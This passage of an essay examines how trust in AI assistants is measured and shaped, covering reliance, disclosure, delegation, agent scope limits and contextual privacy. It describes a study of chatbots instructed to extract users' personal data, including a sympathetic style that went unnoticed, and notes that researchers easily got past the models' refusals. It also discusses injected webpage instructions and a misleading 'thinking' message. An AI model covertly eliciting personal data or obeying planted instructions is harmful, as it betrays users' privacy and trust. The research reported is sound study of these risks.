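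Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a George Mason University website that reviews questionnaires used in human-robot interaction research, gave the scale 46% for how well its designers developed and documented it. They found no definition of trust in the original paper. This is common: Scharowski (2024) observes in the dissertation *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that only a minority of studies of people and AI define trust. The reviewers also note that the designers tested single words but published full statements, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements. Later researchers have partly made up for this.

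Averaging the twelve items is a problem even when an evaluation is meant to measure only attitudes. Scharowski and colleagues point out that a middling score can come from a person who distrusts a system or from one who knows too little about it to have an opinion. It can also come from a user who trusts a chatbot to write poems but has learned to distrust its scientific references, which may be the right attitude. The researchers recommend reporting trust and distrust separately and strongly advise against an overall score.

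The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust looks more promising because its designers expected trust to have several parts. The first version, which Ullman and Malle (2019), in *MDMT*, describe, has 16 items. Anyone who finds an item absurd for the machine in question can choose "Does Not Fit". *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists the 20 items of the second version:

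| Subscale | Items |
|---|---|
| Reliable | reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent |
| Competent | competent, skilled, capable, meticulous |
| Ethical | ethical, principled, moral, has integrity |
| Transparent | transparent, genuine, sincere, candid |
| Benevolent | benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill |

The Multidimensional Measure of Trust covers five reasons for trusting something, which don't correspond to reliance, disclosure and delegation, the three ways of acting on that trust. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust* (2024), the scale's designers define trust as accepting vulnerability because one expects the other party to act in certain ways. The items measure those expectations but not whether the person accepts vulnerability.

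The list's 20 words also include none for discretion, the quality that matters most when someone confides. Nora needs to know whether the assistant and its provider will be discreet. "Candid" is nearly the opposite. An assistant that frankly answered every question, including her husband's questions about what she had said, would deserve a high score for transparency.

Razin and Feigh try to organize the whole field by matching the factors that different questionnaires measure. They suspect that these factors are all facets of one internal model of trust, which is the best theoretical support I have seen for a common quantity. But their model concerns beliefs, and they leave for later how beliefs turn into decisions. They also define trust as a state in which the other party has power over goals that the person doesn't think they could achieve better alone. This definition suits reliance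 and delegation well but disclosure less well, because Nora could keep a secret perfectly well alone.

Other questionnaires may measure disclosure and delegation better. *Measuring trust* uses computer text analysis to compare 46 questionnaires, with 626 items about automation, people and online shopping. Gillespie's inventory includes direct questions about disclosure, though it was designed to measure trust between colleagues and counts delegation as reliance. A high score on either of the two popular scales, however, is evidence that people think well of an AI assistant, but doesn't show what they would tell it or let it do.

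### A workable evaluation

A better evaluation would combine a short attitude questionnaire with behavioural tests of reliance, disclosure and delegation. The questionnaire should ask about the assistant and its provider separately, and report separate scores for trust and distrust. Malle and Ullman suggest that when the researcher can specify the action, a single question, "Do you trust X to do Y?", may be enough. Asking whether people trust the assistant to give answers they can accept, to keep their information safe and to act alone would take three such questions and less than a minute.

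The behavioural tests could have participants spend an hour preparing a custody case for an invented client, with help from an AI assistant and a bonus for good work.

To measure reliance, the researchers have the assistant give 15 answers that matter to the case, five of them deliberately wrong. They record which answers end up in the finished documents.

To measure disclosure, the researchers record which of the 15 sensitive facts in the client's file participants type in. The assistant needs 10 of these facts to do its job. Participants can read the provider's data policy, and they lose part of their bonus if a fact leaks, which is more likely under a careless policy.

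**Delegation.** The assistant offers to take 15 actions. Ten are harmless and easy to undo, such as putting the hearing in a calendar, and five are not, such as sending a settlement offer to the other side. For each action, participants can let the assistant go ahead, ask to see the action first, or do it themselves. Some of the actions they ask to see contain a serious mistake. Approving one of these counts as letting the assistant go ahead, since people often approve requests without reading them.

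Each test measures the percentage of times people go ahead when they should and the percentage of times they hold back when they should. The average of the two is the appropriateness score. Someone who accepts everything gets 100% and 0%, for a score of 50. Someone who refuses everything also scores 50, as does someone who tosses a coin, on average. More trust is not always better, and a simple count of secrets told or emails sent would give a higher score to an assistant that made its users careless.

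Here are results for two invented assistants, Alder and Birch. All the figures are made up.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 90% | 90% |
| Rejected wrong answers | 80% | 20% |
| **Reliance score** | **85** | **55** |
| Shared facts the task needed | 90% | 90% |
| Withheld facts it didn't need | 20% | 80% |
| **Disclosure score** | **55** | **85** |
| Handed over safe actions | 80% | 80% |
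| Held back risky actions | 60% | 60% |
| **Delegation score** | **70** | **70** |
| **Average** | **70** | **70** |

The averages are identical, and users of both assistants went ahead 73% of the time, counting every answer accepted, fact shared and action handed over. They could easily give the same ratings on a trust questionnaire too. But Alder's users tell it far too much, so its developers should find out why people volunteer facts the task doesn't need. Birch's users believe nearly everything it says, so its developers should find out why people miss its mistakes.

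The better choice depends on the user. Nora checks every answer, so Birch's main weakness would do her little harm, but she has a lot to lose from an assistant that draws out more personal information than it needs. Omar asks his assistant about tax and never mentions his private life, so he would be safer with Alder. An organisation that has to make one decision for everybody could set a minimum for each score. With a minimum of 60, both assistants would fail, although their average of 70 looks acceptable.

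The hardest part is deciding what counts as appropriate. An answer about a filing date is right or wrong, but people can reasonably disagree about whether an assistant needs to know why a marriage ended. Before the test, the researchers should have several judges, including a family lawyer and a privacy specialist, classify the facts and actions, and drop any they disagree on. Even then, a participant who prefers to write every email themselves would lose points on delegation, even though that preference isn't a mistake.

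The disclosure test is also less realistic than the others. Participants handle somebody else's secrets, so they have money at stake but nothing to be embarrassed about, and the test can't detect the relief of telling a machine something they would hide from a person. Asking people for their own secrets would be more realistic but could harm them. Researchers could compromise by adding a few mildly embarrassing questions about the participants themselves, letting them skip any question, and deleting the answers once they have recorded whether each person replied.

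Five wrong answers are too few to measure any one person well, since chance could give an individual's percentage a standard deviation of up to 22 points. With 200 people per assistant, chance adds an error of less than two points to the average. The researchers should vary which answers are wrong from one participant to the next, or the result will depend too much on how easy those five mistakes were to spot.

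## How an assistant should respond to reliance and delegation

Users of Birch, the invented assistant that people believed too readily, accepted 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Suppose its developers added a warning to every reply, and this led users to reject one in five of the answers they would otherwise have accepted, whether right or wrong. They would then accept 72% of the right answers and 64% of the wrong ones. In the test described earlier, with ten right answers and five wrong, the average user would go from five mistakes to six.

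Making people trust an assistant less in general is therefore a poor aim, and so is making them trust it more. What matters is whether they rely on each answer as much as its chance of being right deserves. Suppose Omar answers a set of two-option tax questions, and his mistakes have nothing to do with the assistant's. If he is right with probability *u* and the assistant with probability *a*, then when they disagree:

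chance that the assistant is right = *a*(1 − *u*) / [*a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*u*]

Say Omar is right 67% of the time. On questions where the assistant is right 90% of the time, it will be right in about 82% of their disagreements, so he should usually switch. On questions where it is right 55% of the time, it will be right in about 38% of them, so he should usually keep his own answer. Omar can't tell from his general trust in the assistant which kind of question he is facing, but the assistant may have some idea.

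### Adapting to the user's trust

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested assistants that changed what they showed people based on how much those people trusted them. In one task, people with at least an undergraduate degree answered school science questions with two options, and were right 67% of the time without help. In the other, doctors chose among four diagnoses for invented patients, and were right 74% of the time without help.

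Each participant worked through 30 problems. They answered, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, answered again, learned which answer was right, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control its accuracy. It was right 71% of the time in the version whose stated confidence was accurate, and 64% of the time in a version that overstated its confidence.

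Without any special intervention by the AI, doctors with high trust accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher. Across the two tasks, trust had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.95 with how often people switched to the AI's answer. Srinivasan and Thomason averaged people's decisions at each trust level before calculating the correlation, which removes most of the unpredictability of individual decisions, so the correlation looks far stronger than the 0.25 that Spillner and colleagues found.

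The researchers then had the AI add an explanation when a participant's last trust rating was very low or very high. The ranges in the table cover the science task with both versions of the AI and the diagnosis task.

| Last trust rating | What the AI added | Fall in the target error | Rise in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or lower | Three or four sentences supporting its answer | 13–31% (rejecting right answers) | 10–19% |
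| 9 or 10 | One or two reasons its answer might be wrong | 10–23% (accepting wrong answers) | 8–20% |

Showing everyone the same explanations all the time worked less well. Constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate than no explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw an explanation every time stopped believing any of them because many were misleading, since the AI also gave explanations for its wrong answers.

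The researchers combine the two kinds of error by adding the percentage of right answers people rejected to the percentage of wrong answers they accepted. Subtracting the total from 100 gives the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

In another experiment, 60 people answered the science questions with help from a real language model, the fairly small Llama 3.1 8B. At moments of very low or very high trust, the total was 83.5% when the assistant didn't adapt and 68.2% when it did. The gap was therefore nearly twice as large with the adaptive assistant, at 31.8 percentage points compared with 16.5, and accuracy was 67.8% compared with 58.4%.

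Those are large effects for such a small change, but each group had only 20 or 30 people. The comparisons also cover only moments when trust was very low or very high. Because the explanations may themselves have changed people's trust, the low-trust moments in the two groups could have come from different kinds of people by the middle of a session. Comparisons that included every disagreement with the AI avoid this problem, and they mostly showed improvements too, though smaller ones.

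The method also responds to the person's general trust, which is only a rough guide to a particular case. A participant whose trust was 9 was shown reasons for doubt even when the AI was 95% confident and its confidence was accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user, and suggest that future systems take confidence into account.

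### Uncertainty, sources and pauses

The reasons for doubt often included phrases such as "could potentially", so the experiments partly test the effect of expressing uncertainty. At moments of high trust, these phrases don't seem to have made people reject more right answers. The combined total of wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected fell by 19–36%, more than the 10–23% fall in wrong answers accepted, so people must have rejected fewer right answers in at least some of the settings.

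Outside an experiment, the harm from hedging depends on how well the assistant chooses what to hedge on. Suppose it gives Nora 100 dates, five of them wrong. If it hedges on all of them and she discards one in ten, she avoids half a wrong date on average and loses nine or ten right ones. If it hedges only on the ten it is least sure of, three of which are wrong, and she discards half of those, she avoids one or two wrong dates and loses three or four right ones. If she checks the doubtful dates instead of discarding them, she loses only a few minutes.

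Some developers ask for roughly this. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and counts excessive warnings and disclaimers as a fault.

Links to sources are less intrusive, but they help only people who open them. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, people who trusted the AI more used the evidence less, so those who most need to check an answer may be less likely to open a link. An assistant could partly reduce this problem by quoting the relevant line, such as the sentence in the court's order that gives the deadline.

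Asking people to think before they see the AI's answer has had mixed results. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people who made their own prediction first accepted more of the AI's wrong predictions. Everyone in the experiments by Srinivasan and Thomason answered first, so the explanations tested there might work differently in ordinary conversation, where people usually don't.

A pause after the answer looks more promising. When participants with high trust had to wait 10 seconds before giving their final answer to a science question, they relied on the AI more appropriately and became more accurate, even though they received no new information. Some of the benefit of the explanations may therefore come from the time people spend on them, since participants who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer.

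A fifteen-second pause is worthwhile for a diagnosis. But if Nora asks 40 questions a day, pausing on each would take ten minutes, and she would probably look at her phone until each pause ended. It would make more sense to pause only on answers that are both doubtful and important.

### Reliance a user would endorse

A person can rely on answers that are all correct and still be worse off. Anthropic therefore considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, in which case Claude can provide it. That changes if the person has said they want to improve their skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that relying on Claude isn't in their interest.

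OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. In October 2025, the company added a section that discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company doesn't intend to optimise responses for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

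These documents describe what the companies want, which may differ from what their models do. Anthropic warns in *Claude’s new constitution* that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) announced tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec.

Students are a hard case for the reflection test because it doesn't specify which of their reflections counts when they change their minds. Suppose Nora's fourteen-year-old daughter has one algebra problem left at eleven at night. She would happily endorse being told the answer now, but in June, in an exam without an assistant, she might wish she had worked it out herself.

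The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a tutoring product whose developer has told the assistant to give hints rather than solutions. If the student tells the assistant to ignore that instruction, OpenAI wants it to keep giving hints. The assistant can do this because the developer has already decided what is good for the student, but a general assistant usually has no such instruction.

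It helps to consider whether the person needs the result or needs to have produced it. The answer to the daughter's homework problem, the dimensions of an imaginary garden, is of no use to anyone, so the homework is only worthwhile if she does it herself. The assistant could offer the first step and ask whether she wants a hint or is checking an answer she already has. If an adult learning algebra for fun insisted on the solution, the assistant should give it, but a tired fourteen-year-old's insistence is weaker evidence of what she would endorse on reflection.

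Reliance can also change what people endorse. Someone who has let an assistant write every difficult letter for five years may sincerely approve of the arrangement, partly because they now find such letters hard to write. Asking whether they would have approved at the start helps a little, but they may have changed their mind for good reasons.

Some people have no adviser except an assistant. Suppose a tenant named Viktor is facing eviction and can't afford a lawyer. On reflection, he would much rather have one, so in a sense he doesn't endorse relying on the assistant. But testing whether someone would endorse their reliance makes sense only if the test compares options the person has, and Viktor's are the assistant or nobody. If the assistant held back to avoid making him dependent, he would be left without advice.

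On the other hand, Viktor has no lawyer to catch the assistant's mistakes. The assistant should therefore answer him as fully as it can and reserve its caution for the facts that would hurt him most if they were wrong. One of these is his deadline for replying to the court, which he can check in a minute because it is printed on the notice.

The same reasoning applies to emotional support, which Anthropic wants Claude to give while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Suggesting a therapist at the end of every reply would be useless, and probably irritating, to someone who has been on a therapy waiting list for months. Anthropic lets users who only want to vent turn these suggestions off if there are no signs of risk.

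### When an agent should ask, act or stop

Delegation needs rules set in advance, because the user may not see an action until it has happened. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI requires an agent to stay within a scope that it and the user both understand, even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. The scope covers what the agent may try to achieve, what it may spend or use, and when it must pause for approval. OpenAI mentions no change to these rules in its summaries of two later updates.

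An agent therefore needs permission for anything outside the scope, however good the idea. Inside the scope, it makes sense to ask if

*p* × *v* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the action is one the user wouldn't want, *v* is the chance that they would notice this when asked, *L* is what the mistake would cost them, and *c* is the cost of interrupting them.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that Nora doesn't want the non-refundable $600 ticket her agent is about to buy. If she reads requests carefully enough to catch 90% of mistakes, asking her first saves $27 on average, which is well worth a minute of her time. If the agent picks the wrong seat and she can change it with one click, the mistake might cost her the equivalent of 50 cents, so even a 30% chance of it isn't worth asking her about.

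People don't stay that careful, however. After 50 or more requests, the testers who approved commands in Claude Code caught only about 5% of the dangerous ones. If Nora were equally inattentive, asking about the ticket would save her only $1.50. So each question makes the user less likely to read the next one. OpenAI gives this as a reason not to make the scope too narrow, and Anthropic doesn't want Claude to check in more than necessary on simple tasks.

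Agents can often reduce the harm a mistake would do instead of asking about it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails and unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read. OpenAI wants the assistant to suggest archiving the emails, so that the user can recover them, and to show the list of newsletters before unsubscribing. Backing up files before changing them also lets the user recover the originals.

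An agent can also ask less often by getting approval for a plan. A plan shows the user what the agent is trying to achieve, which the user knows more about than the agent does, whereas a single step may mean little to them. The user also decides only once, while they are still paying attention. That may be one reason Claude Code users rejected plans much more often than individual actions. But the user approves a plan before anyone knows what the agent will run into, so the plan needs to include limits and conditions for checking with the user again.

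An agent should stop if it can't finish the task within the scope or if time runs out. (OpenAI requires every scope to have a time limit.) But stopping halfway can do more harm than finishing or never starting. Anthropic compares this to surgery, where a surgeon with doubts should decline to operate rather than stop partway through. An agent should therefore look for problems before its first irreversible step.

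### Rebooking a trip

Suppose Nora has a ticket to Chicago for Thursday evening, a return ticket for Saturday and a hotel room for two nights. On Monday, her lawyer tells her that Friday's mediation has moved to Thursday afternoon. She asks her assistant, which can use her airline and hotel accounts, to rebook the trip.

Nora hasn't said whether she still wants to come home on Saturday. A wrong guess could mean paying to change the flight again, so the assistant should ask, which it can do by proposing a plan. It will move the outward flight to Wednesday evening, leave the return on Saturday, change the hotel booking to match, spend no more than $250 in total, contact nobody and finish tonight. Nora changes the return to Friday because the children will be with her from Saturday morning, which the assistant couldn't have known.

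It then looks up all the prices before paying for anything. Changing the flights costs $180, and moving the hotel booking costs $140. If the assistant had asked Nora to approve each payment separately, she might well have agreed to both, since each is below $250. Together they come to $320, so the assistant has to ask her, and it should do so before it buys the flights, while she can still choose a cheaper hotel or different times.

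| Action | What the assistant should do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Compare flights and hotels | Act | It changes nothing |
| Choose an aisle seat, as on the old ticket | Act | She can easily change it |
| Make changes costing up to $250 in total | Act, then tell her | She approved this |
| Spend $320 | Ask | It exceeds her limit |
| Tell the lawyer when she will arrive | Offer a draft | The plan was to contact nobody |
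| Buy the only flight left, which lands after the mediation starts | Stop and tell her | It would defeat the purpose of the trip |

The assistant should take its instructions from Nora and not from the pages it reads. If a travel website has an instruction for visitors to cancel their hotel before changing a flight, the assistant should treat it as information about the website rather than as a command. OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to treat such instructions this way unless someone with authority says otherwise.

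Now suppose Nora agrees to the $320 and goes to bed. The assistant pays for the flights, but by then the hotel has no room for Wednesday. A hotel across the street has a room at the same price with free cancellation. On a strict reading of OpenAI's rule, the assistant can't book it, because she authorised a change to her existing booking, not a new one.

That seems too strict in this case, since she could cancel the booking in the morning at no cost. But if an agent can make an exception whenever it judges one harmless, the limits are only as reliable as its judgement, and the user can no longer predict what it will do. It would be better to agree on the exception in advance. Hotels often fill up, so the assistant could have asked at the start whether it could reserve a refundable room nearby if hers wasn't available.

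### Is it manipulative to adjust someone's trust?

If an assistant decides that Nora trusts it too much and shows her reasons for doubt she didn't ask for, she could object that it is paternalistic because it interferes with her decision for her own good. She could also object that it is manipulative because it influences her in a way that bypasses her judgement. One objection can apply without the other. For example, a ten-second pause is somewhat paternalistic, but it isn't manipulative if the assistant says what the pause is for.

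One method that Srinivasan and Thomason tested does seem manipulative. When participants' trust was low, they saw the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the answer appeared. The researchers hoped people would take the answer more seriously if they thought the AI had reasoned more deeply, but it hadn't done any extra reasoning. The message didn't make people more accurate or their reliance more appropriate, so there is little reason to use it.

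The explanations are harder to judge because, although each can be accurate, people who doubt the AI see only reasons to believe it, and people who believe it see only reasons to doubt it. Anthropic wants Claude never to try to create a false impression, and it counts selective emphasis as one way of doing so. One defence is that the explanations are meant to correct a mistaken impression the user already has. An assistant could also let everyone open both sets of reasons and change only which one appears first.

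Anthropic suggests treating it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence them, or expects they would be upset to find out. Nora might not mind a note saying "You've accepted my last twenty answers, so here is a reason to check this one," but she might be upset to discover a hidden score for how gullible she was. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust. Researchers could next tell half the participants in a study and see whether the explanations still help them.

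There is also the practical objection that assistants are bad at guessing how much someone trusts them. The participants in these experiments rated their trust after every problem, but ordinary users don't. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the interactions alone. On a scale where 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.5 at detecting very high or very low trust. An assistant would score 0.5 if, for example, half the people it treated as too trusting weren't, and it missed half of those who were. Most of the methods also depended on knowing whether the AI's earlier answers had been right, which a chat assistant often never learns.

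A company could also use the same technique to sell things or keep customers paying, by having the assistant detect when a customer is becoming doubtful and say what would reassure them. The companies' stated intentions are some protection, but users can't easily check whether the assistant gave an explanation because the answer was good or because their trust was falling.

The Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* raises a broader objection to giving Claude the discretion of an experienced professional. People allow professionals that discretion partly because they can be sued, fired or struck off, and none of this can happen to Claude. The argument is a little overstated, since people can sue the company. It is also stronger against some uses of discretion than others. If an assistant refuses to give Nora a date until she has thought about it, it is fair to ask who gave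 it that authority over her. The objection is weaker if the assistant gives her the date and mentions that the court recently changed its calendar, because she still makes the decision.

A confident tone influences people just as a warning does, so no way of presenting an answer is completely neutral. But an assistant can avoid most of these objections by basing its warnings on how sure it is of the answer instead of how much the person seems to trust it. If it is unsure of a filing date, it can tell everyone who asks and show them where to check. This doesn't require guessing anyone's state of mind, and it comes closer to matching reliance to the case at hand. Adapting to trust could then be a setting that people turn on if they want it.

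## How an assistant should respond to disclosure

An assistant that is honest about how sure it is of a filing date can still belong to a company that sells its users' conversations. When Nora decides whether to tell it what her husband earns, its accuracy helps her judge what she might gain, but is almost no help in judging what she might lose. Her possible loss depends on what the company stores and for how long, who can read it, whether the company trains new models on it, and who else receives it.

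An assistant's warmth is no better a guide to the risk. Careful and careless providers both want a pleasant assistant, because customers like one. If nine in ten of each have one, a pleasant assistant shouldn't change Nora's opinion of the provider. A company that makes money from personal information may even have more reason than others to make its assistant sympathetic.

### Chatbots built to collect personal information

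Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues tested this with a randomised experiment in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025). They made 12 chatbots by giving each of three freely available language models four different sets of instructions. One set produced an ordinary chatbot, and the other three told the chatbot to collect personal information, each in a different style. In the direct style, the chatbot simply asked for it. In the benefit style, it dealt with the user's request first and then asked. In the reciprocal style, it did the same but added sympathy, short stories about other people's experiences and assurances of confidentiality.

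Each of the 502 participants talked to one chatbot about whatever they liked and then answered questions about it. They learned the study's full purpose only at the end. The researchers used software to count the pieces of personal information in each conversation, looking for 103 kinds, from names to credit card numbers.

Chatbots using the direct and benefit styles collected the most personal data, in similar amounts. Those using the reciprocal style collected less, but much more than the ordinary chatbots, which mostly collected almost none. More than 90% of the people who used a chatbot designed to collect personal data disclosed some. When the researchers instead used an optional form that asked for personal data in exchange for a more personalised chat, only 24% did.

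People noticed the direct and benefit styles, rated both as riskier than the ordinary and reciprocal chatbots, and complained of irrelevant or abrupt questions. One said, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Their trust in the reciprocal chatbots did not differ detectably from their trust in the ordinary ones. The paper's abstract calls this social approach the most effective, which is true only if going unnoticed matters more than how much information the chatbot collects.

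A trust score can't replace a measure of disclosure. People trusted the direct chatbots less than the ordinary ones but told them far more. Participants were assigned to chatbots at random, so the chatbots' instructions must have caused both differences. An evaluator who saw only the trust ratings would have wrongly guessed that people told the ordinary chatbots more.

Some of what people told the direct and benefit chatbots was false, however. The researchers checked a sample of conversations against the recruitment company's records and confirmed that 40 people had invented details. Of these, 33 had been talking to a direct or benefit chatbot, four to a reciprocal one and three to an ordinary one. The software counted details whether or not they were true, so the direct and benefit chatbots probably led by less in true information than in the count. The count also reflects how much people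 disclosed more than how dangerous it was to disclose it. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, and less often gave details such as income or health conditions.

The false answers suggest that an ordinary assistant shouldn't ask for more information than it needs. One participant wanted advice on changing jobs and expected questions about skills, but the chatbot asked for a name and age. Needless questions can make an assistant's advice worse, because someone who has started giving false details may continue when it asks something that matters, such as their age before it discusses a dose of medicine.

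The same three models ran both the ordinary chatbots and the ones that collected personal information, so participants could not have learned which kind they were talking to by testing the model's knowledge.

### One illness, three recipients

The movement of information matters as well as its collection, because information that is harmless in one place can do damage in another. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that fits the norms of its setting. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the theory describes any movement of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (whoever the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition on which it passes, such as consent or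 confidentiality).

Suppose Nora is being treated for depression and sees a therapist on Tuesday mornings. She asks her assistant to help with a letter to her manager about starting late on Tuesdays, and mentions why. A few weeks later, the assistant helps her with a custody proposal.

| | Nora asks for help | The letter names her illness | The custody proposal names it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Nora | Nora, using the assistant's draft | Nora, using the assistant's draft |
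| Recipient | The assistant and its provider | Her manager | Her husband's lawyer |
| Subject | Nora | Nora | Nora |
| Type of information | A diagnosis | A diagnosis | A diagnosis |
| Transmission principle | For writing the letter only | She never said to include it | She never agreed to this use |

The diagnosis is the same each time, but the recipient and the terms on which she shares it change. Telling the assistant seems reasonable if the provider keeps to those terms. The letter probably needs to mention only a regular medical appointment, so the assistant should leave the diagnosis out of its draft and tell her she can add it if she wants a formal adjustment at work. Including the diagnosis in the custody proposal might reduce the time she gets with her children.

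An assistant should also be more sparing with information about someone who isn't there to object. If Nora's daughter were the one with depression, Nora would still be the sender, but the risk would fall on a fourteen-year-old who may not know about the conversation.

The theory is hard to apply to chatbots, partly because it compares each flow of information with an established norm, and people have used chatbots for only a few years. Patients and doctors broadly agree on what a doctor may do with a diagnosis. It is much less clear whether Nora's assistant should follow the norms for a doctor, a search engine or a friend. The people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed wrongly assumed that the legal rules for therapists applied to chatbots.

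### What users find acceptable

To find out which norms users hold, Tran and colleagues showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which an organisation received the user's ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios varied seven details at random: who received the conversations, where the recipient was based, the purpose, which conversations were included, whether the user had consented or at least knew, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether someone had removed identifying details. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them.

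Users disliked most of the data sharing they were asked about, with average scores of 38 for appropriateness and 67 for concern. Their answers did not detectably depend on whether the recipient was a hospital, an insurance company or a big technology company, or on whether the purpose was advertising or research. Only consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details mattered. Tran and colleagues conclude that users care more about procedural safeguards than about the trustworthiness of the recipient.

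Those safeguards had small effects, though. Collecting the data without telling the user lowered appropriateness by 4.2 points compared with asking first. Leaving in identifying details lowered it by 2.0 points, and not anonymising the conversations lowered it by 1.4. Even with every safeguard in place, the model's estimate of appropriateness for an American hospital using the conversations to improve people's experience of AI is about 41, which is still on the disapproving side of the midpoint.

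Contextual integrity treats the recipient as central, so it does not easily explain why the recipient had no effect here. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a large effect on these ratings. For example, the difference between a technology company and a hospital was 1.3 points (95% confidence interval about −0.8 to 3.4). But participants read 30 nearly identical paragraphs and may have stopped noticing the details. The recipients were also all institutions with no personal connection to the participant. Nora would surely care whether her diagnosis went to a university researcher or to her husband's lawyer.

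Telling people that their data had been collected scored only 0.4 points lower than asking for consent beforehand, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People objected to not knowing about the collection. An assistant that explains what happens to a conversation may therefore address much of the concern these ratings can detect, though telling people about a use does not replace letting them refuse it.

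About 47% of the respondents had asked ChatGPT about health and 35% about personal finances, although on average the respondents disagreed that their chats would stay private. They were much less willing to give a chatbot access to their email in exchange for more personalised responses, rating their willingness at 17 out of 100 on average. Agents often need that kind of access to do anything useful, but people might answer differently if it would save them an hour of email each day.

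### Noticing what is in a message

People can't weigh a risk they haven't noticed. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students use an imitation of ChatGPT for everyday tasks such as summarising emails and finding a clause in a housing contract. They had planted invented names, addresses, social security numbers and other sensitive details in the documents, and did not tell the students that the study was about privacy.

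In the first session, eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about privacy and shared most of the sensitive details. One left out a few, and one hardly used the chatbot. In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a message containing certain kinds of personal detail. It listed the details and offered to remove them, replace them with fake ones or make some of them vaguer. Eight students then disguised some or all of the listed details.

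The students' reasons were mostly practical. They kept a detail if they thought the chatbot needed it, and removed it if it seemed irrelevant or particularly sensitive. Several cared about convenience, and one said he wouldn't normally bother but the panel made it easy. Students disagreed about whose information deserved more care. One was more protective of her own details than of other people's, which she admitted was "not good", while another didn't mind sharing details that were only his own.

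The study can't show how many ordinary users would do the same. Ten computer science students are an unusual group, the secrets were invented, and everyone used the version without the panel first. Participants could also have guessed from the privacy panel what the researchers were interested in. But the change was large, and it fits the idea that people often share personal details through inattention rather than trust.

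The panel may also have given students a false sense of security. The researchers had designed it to ignore health and financial details, and it carried a note that it might not catch everything. Only one student looked for other sensitive details. Four more noticed some, such as a bank account number, or suspected there were some, but did nothing. A tool that warned Nora about her phone number but not her diagnosis could leave her thinking the rest of the message was safe.

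### Asking for less and repeating less

An assistant should ask only for what the task needs. For the letter to Nora's manager, it needs to know which mornings and what time she could start, but not the therapist's name or the illness. When a task does need sensitive facts, the assistant should ask for them and explain why. If someone wants to know whether a painkiller is safe to take, the assistant has to ask what else they are taking, including anything illegal.

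The assistant can also offer to work without names. If Nora is about to paste in a claim file from work, it could suggest calling the people Claimant A and Doctor B. The labels should be distinct because, for several of the students, the panel gave everyone the same fake name and the chatbot couldn't tell them apart. Ideally, software on Nora's own device would replace the names before she sends the file, because any name the assistant removes has already reached the provider. The assistant shouldn't call the result anonymous, since the remaining facts might still identify someone.

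Explaining what the provider keeps is harder, because the assistant may not have that information. The provider can change its policy after training the model, so it should give the assistant an up-to-date summary of what it stores, for how long, and who may read it. If the assistant has no such summary, it should say so and point to the policy. The assistant should also explain what each setting does. Opting out of training and turning off memory are different, and neither necessarily deletes the conversation from the provider's records. None of the students looked for these two settings in their first session, although both were in the profile menu. Once the panel displayed them, eight students took an interest and five used at least one.

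Finally, an assistant should be careful about bringing up sensitive details again. If Nora opens it a week later to plan the school holidays with her children beside her, it shouldn't begin by asking how therapy is going. It can still use the information. If she tries to arrange something for a Tuesday morning, it can remind her that she is usually busy then.

### What developers have written down

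Anthropic and OpenAI have rules on some of the privacy questions that disclosure raises. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse to help collect users' data without authorisation or violate their privacy, even if the business deploying Claude asks for it. OpenAI's Model Spec instructs the assistant not to give out private or sensitive information about people, even when it is available online.

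Such rules apply to what the assistant does in a conversation. The provider's policies and settings determine what happens to the conversation afterwards, and these may be less protective. Nezhad and colleagues note that ChatGPT uses people's content for training by default, and that researchers have found the opt-out hard to discover.

A model's refusals are also a limited defence against a company that wants the data. The models in the experiment by Zhan and colleagues refused plain instructions to ask users for personal information, but the researchers got round this fairly easily. Those models were small by today's standards, and newer ones may be harder to misuse. Even so, users would have to trust whoever wrote the instructions, and they usually can't tell who that is.

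### Agents that write to other people

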